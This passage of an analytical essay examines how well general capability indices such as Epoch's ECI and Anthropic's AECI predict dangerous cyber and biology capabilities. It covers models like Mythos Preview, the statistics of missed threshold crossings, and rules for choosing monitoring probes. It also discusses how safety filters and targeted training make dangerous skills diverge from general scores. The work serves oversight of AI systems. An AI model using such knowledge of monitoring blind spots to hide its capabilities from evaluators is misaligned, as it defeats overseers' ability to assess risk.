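The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore can't say whether the model could attack a well-defended system. Each attempt was also limited to 100 million tokens. Results were still improving at that limit, so a higher one could raise the same model's score.

### Measuring the jump

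The results on individual tests don't show whether the model was unusually good at cybersecurity or just better overall. Telling these apart requires a cyber index and a general index on comparable scales.

#### How Epoch built the Cyber ECI

Epoch AI could not build a cyber index from the general ECI's benchmarks, because almost none of them test cybersecurity. For the same reason, the general ECI would hardly change if a model became much better at hacking and at nothing else, so anyone monitoring only that index could miss the improvement.

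Epoch AI therefore added 34 cyber benchmarks and fitted them together with the general ones. Models with results on both kinds of test link the two sets, so the difficulty of a hacking challenge and a mathematics exam can be measured on the same scale. The remaining steps are the same as for Epoch's other domain indices.

The evidence is less broad than the number 34 suggests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes only about fifteen benchmarks. The count reaches 34 if each of AISI's four difficulty levels, its two simulated networks, two versions of an OpenAI test, and 15 internal OpenAI simulations is a separate benchmark. In that case, half of the 34 are OpenAI's own tests. Their results come from OpenAI's reports on its own models, so they don't directly affect a Claude model's score. Only one of the roughly fifteen benchmarks, from Microsoft, focuses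 on defense.

#### The lead over the trend

Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the linear trend in the Cyber ECI since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. It estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Mythos Preview's lead was probably larger, though the intervals overlap.

These figures apply to the version that Project Glasswing members received in April. Some of the first comparisons used an earlier internal version that was close to GPT-5.5, which accounts for part of the public disagreement about whether the model was exceptional. The difference between versions may also explain why AISI at first reported that Mythos Preview could not complete a second simulated network. According to Epoch AI, the April version later completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI did not publish the average number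 of steps, so Epoch could not include that result in the index.

Older benchmarks also understated the jump. A monitor who ran only CyberGym, in which models reproduce known software flaws, would have thought Mythos Preview nearly equal to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model that Anthropic released later. Anthropic reports CyberGym scores of 83.1% for Mythos Preview and 78.8% for Opus 4.8. On the newer ExploitBench, which has a maximum score of 16, the two models scored 9.90 and 5.45.

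#### Finding flaws and exploiting them

An attacker has to find a weakness in software and then develop a way to exploit it. Most of the benchmarks in the Cyber ECI measure exploitation. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploitation, but is less sure how much of an advance it was in finding weaknesses.

Newly recorded serious flaws at 21 notable organizations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, so part of the increase may come from more searching. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited software library, used the model on code that other AI tools had already searched, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The startup AISLE claims that some small open models can also recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

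In Anthropic's internal OSS-Fuzz test, the model looks for unknown flaws without hints and then tries to exploit them. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 failed to score on 61.5% of the roughly 830 targets, compared with 23.3% for Mythos Preview, so Opus 4.8 found a usable flaw in about 38% of the targets and Mythos Preview in about 77%. Epoch AI gives 61.5% as Opus 4.8's success rate. Epoch cites a later Anthropic report, so a new run could have produced the same number by coincidence, but Epoch more likely mistook the failure rate for the success rate. If so, Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws is larger than Epoch's discussion suggests.

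### Was the model also ahead on everything else?

A seven-month lead in cybersecurity would be evidence against the general factor only if the early version of Mythos Preview had a smaller lead in other areas. Epoch AI has no general ECI for this version because too few of the general benchmarks have results for it.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus argues that the model was "not actually far off trend" on the ECI. If he is right, most of the model's lead in cybersecurity was specific to that field. But he relies on a graph by the technology writer Ramez Naam, and doesn't give a number or explain how Naam placed the model on the scale.

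#### Anthropic's own index

Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, called the AECI. It uses Epoch's method and covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. A system card is the report on a model's tests that a developer publishes at release. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic used the AECI to check whether progress had sped up. It fitted one straight line to the scores of its leading models up to a chosen release and another to the scores from that release on, then divided the later slope by the earlier one.

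The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where Anthropic placed the break. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the card, reports that the slope rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year with the break at Claude Opus 4.6, which gives the highest ratio. The line after that break connects only two models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so a small error in either score could change its slope greatly. Breaks at the two models before Opus 4.6 gave ratios of about 2.

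The distance from the old trend is easier to compare with the cyber result. Anthropic later said that Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above the old trend, which rose by 13.6 points a year, as quoted in a comment on the essay *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. The model was therefore about 5 months ahead of the trend in general capability (5.8 / 13.6 = 0.43 years), compared with about 7 months in cybersecurity.

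Both estimates are imprecise. Anthropic describes the error bars for Mythos Preview as quite large. The 95% interval for the model's successor, Claude Mythos 5, extends about 4 points either way. If Mythos Preview's interval is equally wide, its general lead was between 1.5 and 9 months. Combining this range with Epoch's interval puts the difference between the cyber lead and the general lead at roughly −4 to +8 months, assuming the errors are independent and normally distributed.

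Marcus and Anthropic also disagree less than they seem to. A distance of 5.8 points is only a little larger than the uncertainty, so "close to the trend" and "a departure from the trend" are both reasonable descriptions.

Two other problems could bias the comparison in opposite directions. Anthropic names only a handful of the benchmarks in its index. If many of the others involve cybersecurity, the AECI counts part of the cyber lead as general. Anthropic also says that most of its benchmarks are too easy for Mythos Preview. The general lead may therefore be larger than the index shows, just as the cybersecurity lead looked small until harder tests became available.

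The most likely explanation is that Mythos Preview was well ahead in general capability and slightly further ahead in cybersecurity. General improvement would then account for about 5 of the 7 months. The data are also consistent with it accounting for all 7 months or only a small part of them.

#### Small differences in capability, large differences in results

A lead of a few months can make a very large difference on a dangerous task. In one of Anthropic's tests, models try to turn known flaws in an old version of Firefox into working exploits. Anthropic published results for three models, along with AECI scores calculated from the same 11 evaluations.

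| Model | AECI | Full exploits | At least partial success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 154.1 | 1.2% | 35.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 155.5 | 8.8% | 68.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 158.3 | 70.8% | 86.8% |

Mythos Preview is only 2.8 points above Opus 4.8 in general capability but produced eight times as many full exploits (71% versus 8.8%). On an ordinary benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope (0.21, one of the steeper in Epoch's examples), the same gap would raise a score from 8.8% to only about 15%.

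This result may not reflect a separate jump in cybersecurity, because the results for all three models are compatible with a task on which success rises very steeply with general capability. Opus 4.8 is only 1.4 points above Opus 4.7 but produced about seven times as many full exploits. An S-shaped curve through those two results has a slope of about 1.5 and predicts 86% for Mythos Preview, which is more than it achieved.

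Such a steep rise is plausible on this test. In its first report, Anthropic found that almost all of Mythos Preview's successful attempts used the same two flaws. The test therefore had, in effect, very few questions, and a model that could exploit those two flaws would succeed on nearly all of it. When Anthropic removed both flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models.

The calculation depends on AECI differences that are smaller than their probable errors. Opus 4.7 may also be a poor model to fit the curve to. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7* mentions that the company tried to selectively reduce the model's cyber capabilities during training. If this worked, Opus 4.7's exploit score is too low for its general capability, and the curve is too steep.

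A monitor could have missed the jump under either explanation. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.6 had developed working exploits for such flaws only twice in several hundred attempts. Because nearly every result was zero, nobody could have estimated how steeply success would rise with general capability.

### Equal general scores, unequal cyber skills

Two later models provide a better test because their general scores are almost the same. Anthropic puts Claude Opus 5 at 162.1 on the AECI and Mythos 5 at 161.3. Anthropic did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks. In its tests, Opus 5 was generally better at cybersecurity than Opus 4.8 but worse than Mythos 5, although it came close to Mythos 5 in some cases.

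A monitor relying on the general index would expect Opus 5 and Mythos 5 to have equal cyber skills, and would miss Mythos 5's advantage. Yet Opus 5 also shows that general improvement can raise cyber skills a lot. Anthropic attributes the model's cyber skills mostly to such improvement, since the company had not aimed for them. Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 supports Burnham's deep world, while its gap to Mythos 5 fits the contingent one. The gap could come from targeted training, but the models may also differ in other ways, such as size.

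The general scores may also differ more than they appear to. The 95% intervals run from 158.0 to 167.3 for Opus 5 and from 157.3 to 165.4 for Mythos 5. If the errors are independent, Mythos 5 could be about 5 points ahead, which is nearly five months of progress. That lead might explain its better cyber results without any separate ability.

Mythos 5 was only modestly better at cybersecurity than Mythos Preview. On CyScenarioBench, which requires models to complete whole attack scenarios, Epoch AI lists 36.7% for Mythos 5, 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Opus 4.8. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark both scored 0%. When models fail so many of a test's tasks, two of them can have the same score even if one is much closer to succeeding.

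#### A long biology task

Anthropic also compared Opus 5 and Mythos 5 by having each run a protein-design project on its own, with 24 hours, a $10,000 budget and a target of 30 designs. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, ranked and checked. Opus 5 had two attempts, at different effort settings. In one it delivered 17 unranked designs and gave up part of the goal, and in the other it delivered nothing. It kept getting stuck checking its own work.

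Designing proteins is ordinary research, but Anthropic considers this kind of open-ended project relevant to whether a model could help develop a biological weapon. The results differ from those for hazardous knowledge, where exam scores closely followed general capability. They are weak evidence at most, because there were only three runs and the Opus 5 tested was an early version. A developer might also be able to correct the excessive checking with a little more training, and Opus 5's performance on such projects could then improve quickly while its general score stayed almost the same.

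### When developers hold a capability back

Developers can also deliberately weaken the link between general and dangerous capabilities. Anthropic tried to reduce the cyber skills of Opus 4.7. The model was about 1 point above the general trend, according to the statement quoted under *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. If the reduction worked, a forecast based on the model's general score would overestimate its cyber skills.

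Safeguards added after training can have a much larger effect. Anthropic ran CyberGym with and without the filters that block harmful cyber requests.

| Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.1% | 7.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.8% | 1.0% |

The more capable model scores higher than the other without safeguards but lower with them, so the correlation with general capability reverses. On the Firefox test, neither model scored any points with safeguards on. Anthropic also released its next model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, blocks high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 is the same model without those blocks, available to a small number of trusted partners.

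Results with safeguards show what an ordinary user can get from a model, while results without them show what someone could do after getting around the filters or stealing the model. General capability predicts only the results without safeguards, so mixing the two in one score matrix would make the general factor look like a worse guide to dangerous capabilities than it is.

Removing knowledge during training is different because it changes the model itself. Researchers use WMDP partly to test removal methods. If only some developers adopt these methods, models with the same general score will differ more in hazardous knowledge than they did in 2024, and the correlations that Ren and colleagues found will weaken.

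## What would a small monitoring set miss, and what reduces the misses?

If a monitor estimates every dangerous capability from a few general benchmarks, most of the estimates will be fairly close. But they will be too low for models that are much better at one dangerous task than their general scores suggest, and those models are among the ones that call for a warning.

### The chance of a missed crossing

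Take one dangerous domain, such as breaking into computer networks, and suppose the general factor explains 80% of the differences between models. A model's level in the domain is then

D = 0.894G + 0.447U

G is the model's score on the general factor, and U is its particular strength or weakness in this domain. G and U are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The squared weights are 0.8 and 0.2, which add up to 1, so D also has a standard deviation of 1. Here a model counts as dangerous if its D is at least 2, which is true of about one model in 44.

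A model with G = 1.5 has a predicted level of 0.894 × 1.5 = 1.34, which is below the threshold of 2. It crosses the threshold if U is above (2 − 1.34) / 0.447 = 1.47, which has a probability of about 7%. With ten such domains and independent residuals, the model has a 0.93¹⁰, or about 48%, chance of staying below the threshold in all of them, so it has about a 52% chance of crossing it in at least one.

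| General score G | Predicted level D | Crosses in one domain | Crosses in at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| 1.0 | 0.89 | 0.7% | 6.5% |
| 1.5 | 1.34 | 7% | 52% |
| 2.0 | 1.79 | 32% | 98% |

A monitor who waits until the predicted level reaches 2 would act only on models with G above 2.24. About 40% of the models past the threshold in a given domain have a G that high. Even though the general factor explains 80% of the variance, the monitor would miss the other 60%, which passed the threshold partly because of a high residual.

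The figures assume that the monitor knows G exactly and that the whole residual is real ability. Estimating G from four other benchmarks raises the 7% to about 9%. If half of the residual variance is noise in the domain test, the chance of a real crossing falls to 2% for one domain and 17% for ten. But BenchPress's prediction intervals suggest that large errors are more common than a normal distribution implies, which would raise the risk for models far below the threshold.

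Residuals in different domains may also correlate, for example because one developer's models handle tools well in all of them. The expected number of crossings for the model with G = 1.5 stays at 0.7, but they tend to occur together. If every pair of residuals correlates at 0.5, the chance of at least one crossing falls from 52% to about 32%, and a model that crosses at least one threshold crosses 2.2 on average. If the residuals are identical, the chance is 7%, but a model that crosses any threshold crosses all ten. Correlated residuals make monitoring easier, because a surprising result in one domain is a reason to test the others.

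### Why more general benchmarks do not help much

The obvious remedy is to run more benchmarks. Suppose that every pair of benchmarks correlates at r, including the domain benchmark that the monitor wants to predict. All the other benchmarks are then equally useful, so the best prediction uses their plain average. The average of k standardized benchmarks has a variance of (1 + (k − 1)r)/k, and its covariance with the domain benchmark is r. Squaring the covariance and dividing by the variance gives the share of the domain benchmark's variance that the average explains:

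kr² / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For r = 0.8, this gives the percentages in the first section's worked example, which rise from 64% with one benchmark towards a limit of 80%. In general, the limit is r. Adding benchmarks improves the estimate of the general factor but gives no information about U, which none of them measures.

The limit is lower for a domain that follows the general factor less closely. If the domain correlates at c with the other benchmarks, and those benchmarks correlate at r with one another, c² replaces r² in the formula and the limit becomes c²/r. With c = 0.5 and r = 0.8, one benchmark explains 25% of the variance and an unlimited number would explain 31%.

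Testing the domain directly reduces the uncertainty more than adding general benchmarks, even if the test is noisy. Suppose the monitor knows G exactly, which leaves a variance of 0.2 in the model's level in the domain, and then runs one domain test whose noise also has a variance of 0.2. Combining the prediction from G with the test result halves the remaining variance to 0.1. The monitor can then account for 90% of the variance in the model's level in the domain, which is more than any number of general benchmarks could explain.

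### Three ways the real risk can be higher

The calculations assume that somebody has already measured how the domain relates to the general factor. If the pool contains no tests of the domain, that correlation is unknown, and there is no reason to expect a well-chosen probe set to cover the domain. Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, tested this by removing one group of related benchmarks at a time, choosing five probes from the rest, and predicting the scores in the removed group. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing each benchmark's average.

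| Collection of scores | Probes chosen without the group | Random probes | Probes chosen to cover the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 MMLU subjects | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| MTEB | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Nine leaderboards merged | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

On MMLU, where one factor links all the subjects, almost any five probes are good enough. On the other two collections, carefully selected probes predicted the missing group no better than randomly selected ones. Accuracy improved when the selection included that group among the scores to predict, even though none of the five probes came from it. On the merged leaderboards, however, the improvement could be due to chance. Selecting probes this way requires scores on the new tests from some existing models. For a new kind of dangerous capability, the monitor therefore has to run the direct test on a number of models before deciding whether it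 can skip the test for later ones.

Specialized training creates a different problem because it changes U without changing G much. If the developer of the model with G = 1.5 trains it on network attacks and this raises U by one unit, the predicted level is still 1.34, but the chance of a crossing rises from 7% to 32%. If the training raises U by two units, the chance is 70%.

Correlations measured on old models can weaken for other reasons too. On HELM Lite, a collection of general tests, Smola chose five probes using 30 early models and used them to predict the scores of 61 later ones. R² was 0.37 relative to the later models' own average, about 0.31 lower than when old and new models were mixed at random. The drop was similar for every selection rule. So a probe set that looks accurate in ordinary cross-validation may do much worse on next year's models.

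The final problem is that the score curve is steep near the danger threshold. In the equation for Epoch AI's index, a score rises from 10% to 90% over 4.4/α index points, where α is the benchmark's slope. The next table applies this to Epoch AI's two example benchmarks and to the steep curve that fit Anthropic's Firefox exploit results. It assumes that the best models gain 14 index points a year.

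| Test | Slope α | Points from 10% to 90% | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML | 0.08 | 55 | 3.9 years |
| ARC-AGI | 0.21 | 21 | 1.5 years |
| Firefox exploits | 1.5 | 2.9 | 2.5 months |

The Firefox slope is a rough estimate from two scores. If it is close to right, almost all of the rise happens within a general index's margin of error and could fall between two releases. In that case, a monitor would see one model that can hardly do the task and then one that usually can.

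*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI progress, gives a reason to distrust any distance between models on such an index. Those distances depend on assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same shape apart from its position and slope. Other shapes can fit the data about as well and would space the models differently. The order of the models is much more robust, so a rule such as "run all the direct tests on any model that ranks above every earlier one" is safer than one that requires a gain of, say, five points.

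### The case for keeping the set small

Direct tests are expensive to run, but general exams can be made very cheap by using fewer questions. On MMLU, Smola's method, which accounts for the cost of each subject, reached an R² of 0.84 with 1% of the questions.

Using many noisy tests also produces many false alarms. Suppose a model's true level is a safe 1.5 in all ten domains, and each test has an error of 0.4 standard deviations. Each test then has an 11% chance of giving a result above 2, and the chance that at least one does is 67%. If a monitor raised the alarm for most harmless models, developers and officials would soon stop paying attention.

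A general score helps identify which domain test results to doubt. Suppose a domain test gives 2.1. If the general score predicted only 1.0, weighting the prediction and the test by their precision gives a best estimate of 1.6 and a 10% chance that the model is past the threshold. If the general score predicted 1.8, the same test result gives a 46% chance. This weighting is valid only if the old relation between the domain and the general factor still holds, so a surprising result is a reason to run a second test rather than just lower the estimate.

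The best argument for a general index is that it can trigger direct tests early. Waiting until the predicted level reached 2 missed 60% of the dangerous models in a domain. Running the direct tests on every model with G above 1, which is far below the level at which anyone would predict danger, catches about 99% of the dangerous models and requires testing only 16% of all models.

This trigger saves little testing of the models that matter most, because a leading developer's new flagship will nearly always be in the top 16% and get the direct tests anyway. It mainly spares small models and those that lag behind. It also misses a model trained for one dangerous task and little else. But it would save a great deal of work for a regulator who faces hundreds of open models a year.

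### Choosing probes by prediction or by uncertainty

A monitor who can run only a few tests needs a rule for choosing them. BenchPress adds whichever benchmark most reduces the error on all the known scores. Another rule, greedy entropy, adds the benchmark whose score is still most uncertain. Researchers have used it since the 2000s to place sensors, for example to measure temperature in a building, and Smola applied it to benchmarks.

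Entropy here measures how uncertain a set of scores is. For scores that follow a normal distribution, the rule comes down to calculating how much variance each benchmark j still has once the scores on the chosen set A are known:

remaining variance of j = Σⱼⱼ − Σⱼ_A (Σ_AA)⁻¹ Σ_Aⱼ

Σ is the table of covariances between benchmarks, and the subscripts indicate parts of it. With standardized scores and one benchmark already chosen, the formula reduces to 1 − r², where r is a candidate's correlation with the chosen benchmark. A candidate with r = 0.9 has 19% of its variance left unexplained, and one with r = 0.5 has 75%, so the rule picks the second. It then recalculates the remaining variances and picks again.

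The first version of Smola's paper proposed both this rule and one based on mutual information, which measures how much the chosen benchmarks reveal about the others. Smola preferred mutual information there, but only because of how rounding errors had broken a tie. In the current version, Smola recommends neither for predicting scores, because both did significantly worse than a third rule, facility location, in about half of the settings and never significantly better. Facility location adds up each benchmark's correlation with its closest probe and picks the next probe to raise that total the most. The table gives the R² on the remaining benchmarks with five probes.

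| Collection of scores | Facility location | Entropy | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 MMLU subjects | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| MTEB | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Nine leaderboards merged | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| BenchPress data | 0.05 | −0.30 | 0.12 |

On the merged leaderboards, the entropy rule did worse than picking benchmarks at random. The rule adds the benchmark that those already chosen predict worst, and that benchmark often predicts the others poorly too.

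The low R² on the BenchPress data doesn't necessarily contradict the 4.6-point median error that Zeng and Papailiopoulos report. Smola used an earlier version of the table and a different prediction method, and R² depends heavily on large errors, which have little effect on a median. With another way of estimating the correlations, the R² for facility location rose to 0.29. It is more worrying that, for a rule close to BenchPress's own, the estimated correlations implied that five probes would explain 76% of the variance, when the measured R² was −0.09. A monitor with sparse data can't rely on explained variance calculated from the same data.

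Monitoring requires more than predicting the rest of the scores well. The probe sets that predict best contain tests that resemble many others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos extended theirs to ten benchmarks under two measures of error, each with and without a cost limit. None of the four resulting sets includes a test devoted to cybersecurity or dangerous biology, although the cybersecurity test CyberGym was available. One of the sets with a cost limit includes two years of the same mathematics contest, which mainly averages out noise. The entropy rule instead selects tests that the others can't replace, which is closer to what a monitor needs.

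But the entropy rule also picks tests for the wrong reasons. Suppose two candidates each have 35% of their variance left unexplained by the tests already chosen. For a simulated network attack, most of that variance reflects real ability, but for a set of 30 puzzles, most of it is luck. The rule ranks them equally. It also favors contaminated tests. Smola raised the scores of 30% of the models on one benchmark to simulate leaked questions. On MTEB, the entropy rule then placed that benchmark among its first five choices in 90% of the trials, while facility location never did. A monitor could correct for this by subtracting the estimated noise and multiplying what remains by the harm a miss would do. Someone has to judge that harm, because the scores contain no information about it.

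### Direct tests where a miss is costly

Weighing the harm from misses favors using a general index for most capabilities and direct tests for the few where a miss would be disastrous. If the tests are accurate, directly testing three of the ten domains lowers the chance of an undetected crossing from 52% to 40% for the model with G = 1.5, and testing five lowers it to 30%. The benefit is larger if the domains differ in importance, since the monitor can start with those where a miss would do the most harm.

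A simple rule is to run a test if the chance of a crossing times the harm from missing it exceeds the cost of the test. At G = 1.5, this justifies testing a domain if the harm from a miss would be more than about 14 times the cost of the test. At G = 1, the harm would have to be more than about 150 times the cost. For a capability that could lead to many deaths, the harm would easily exceed even that, so direct tests are worth running long before the general score suggests danger.

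Smola mentions that a monitor can first fix some mandatory benchmarks and then use the automatic selection rule to choose others that complement them. He also suggests running the full set from time to time to check whether the correlations still hold.

### Alarms for surprising scores

A monitor can also flag a score that falls outside its predicted interval. The monitor still has to run the domain test, but learns more from each result. A model that scores far above its prediction may have had specialized training or seen the questions. If it scores far below, the software around it may have failed or its safeguards may have blocked the task.

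Widening the intervals reduces false alarms but also makes the monitor miss more specialized models. A 90% interval leaves a 5% chance that an ordinary model scores above it. With ten independent domains, 40% of ordinary models would set off at least one alarm for a high score. If specialized training raises a model's level in one domain by one standard deviation, the alarm for that domain goes off 72% of the time. Widening the intervals enough to reduce the share of ordinary models with an alarm to 5% would lower that detection rate to 37%.

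A narrow interval can be falsely reassuring. In Smola's formula, the remaining variance depends on which benchmarks the monitor ran, not on the scores, so a model with an unusual score profile gets an interval as wide as a typical model's. BenchPress's intervals are better in this respect because they widen when prediction methods disagree.

A residual alarm also has to be used alongside a fixed danger threshold. A model that scores 2.2, as predicted, is dangerous but sets off no alarm. The alarm does go off for a harmless, weak model that scores 0 instead of the predicted −1, and that result may still be useful as the first sign of a training method that others will apply to stronger models.

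| Design | Main strength | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Probes that best predict the rest | Cheap estimates of ordinary scores | Unusual strength in any untested domain |
| Probes with the greatest remaining uncertainty | Finds tests that others can't replace | Dangerous domains, if noisy or contaminated tests take their places |
| General index plus direct tests | Measures the chosen dangers themselves | Dangers that nobody chose to test |
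| Alarm for scores outside their interval | Detects specialized training and faulty set-ups | Dangerous models that are strong at everything |

### How Anthropic and Epoch AI combine the two

Two Anthropic system cards from 2026 describe a version of the mixed design. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports separate tests in chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and dangerous forms of misalignment. It also concludes that, overall, Opus 4.8 does not advance the frontier beyond Anthropic's most capable model. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 likewise compares the model with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed, and says that Opus 5 is not more capable overall.

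These claims are about the order of models, which is the more dependable part of a general measurement. A less capable model could still be ahead in one domain, so the separate tests are also needed. Those tests show large differences in cybersecurity. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests in its system card, including OSS-Fuzz and the Firefox test.

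General capability is also a trigger in Anthropic's safety policy. *Section 2* of an outside summary of the Mythos Preview system card explains the version adopted in February 2026. If a new model is "significantly more capable", Anthropic must discuss how the model affects its previous Risk Report, which covers all the company's models. The policy now relies less on fixed capability thresholds and more on an overall judgment of risk.

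Anthropic uses its capability index for a narrower purpose, which is to watch for an acceleration that could be a sign of AI systems speeding up their own improvement, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, from the same summary. The company kept Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's capabilities in one domain, cybersecurity, and not because of the index. *Section 1* of the summary says that the safety policy did not require that restriction either.

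Epoch AI publishes general and domain indices that outsiders can use to look for unusual strengths, but only in models with enough results. A general score requires at least four benchmarks, and a domain score at least two. A model can therefore have one score without the other, as the early version of Mythos Preview did. The cyber index may also lag behind updates to the general one. An outside monitor may be unable to calculate a residual for a new model, when it would be most interesting.

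Direct tests can stop working too. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined how Anthropic judged whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. The model had reached the top of most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The company concluded that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher, and that the risk was therefore very low for this model and for less capable ones. If a company extends one judgment to many models based on their general capability, any error in that judgment extends to them too.

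By August 2026, the problem also affected a stronger system. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a model that the company's Risk Report calls Model 2. It scored about 1.5 points above Claude Mythos 5 on Anthropic's index, with wide error bars, and had not gone through the full set of pre-release tests. Anthropic's clearest tests no longer showed any improvement, so for a time an imprecise general score was among the few numbers available for the company's strongest known model.

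In the same report, Anthropic also changed its danger threshold for novel weapons. The threshold used to apply to AI that could "significantly help" someone build them, and now applies to AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, which seems to be a higher bar. Such a change can matter more than the choice of benchmarks. In the example at the start of this section, raising the threshold from 2 to 2.5 reduces the chance from 7% to 0.5% that the model with G = 1.5 has crossed it.
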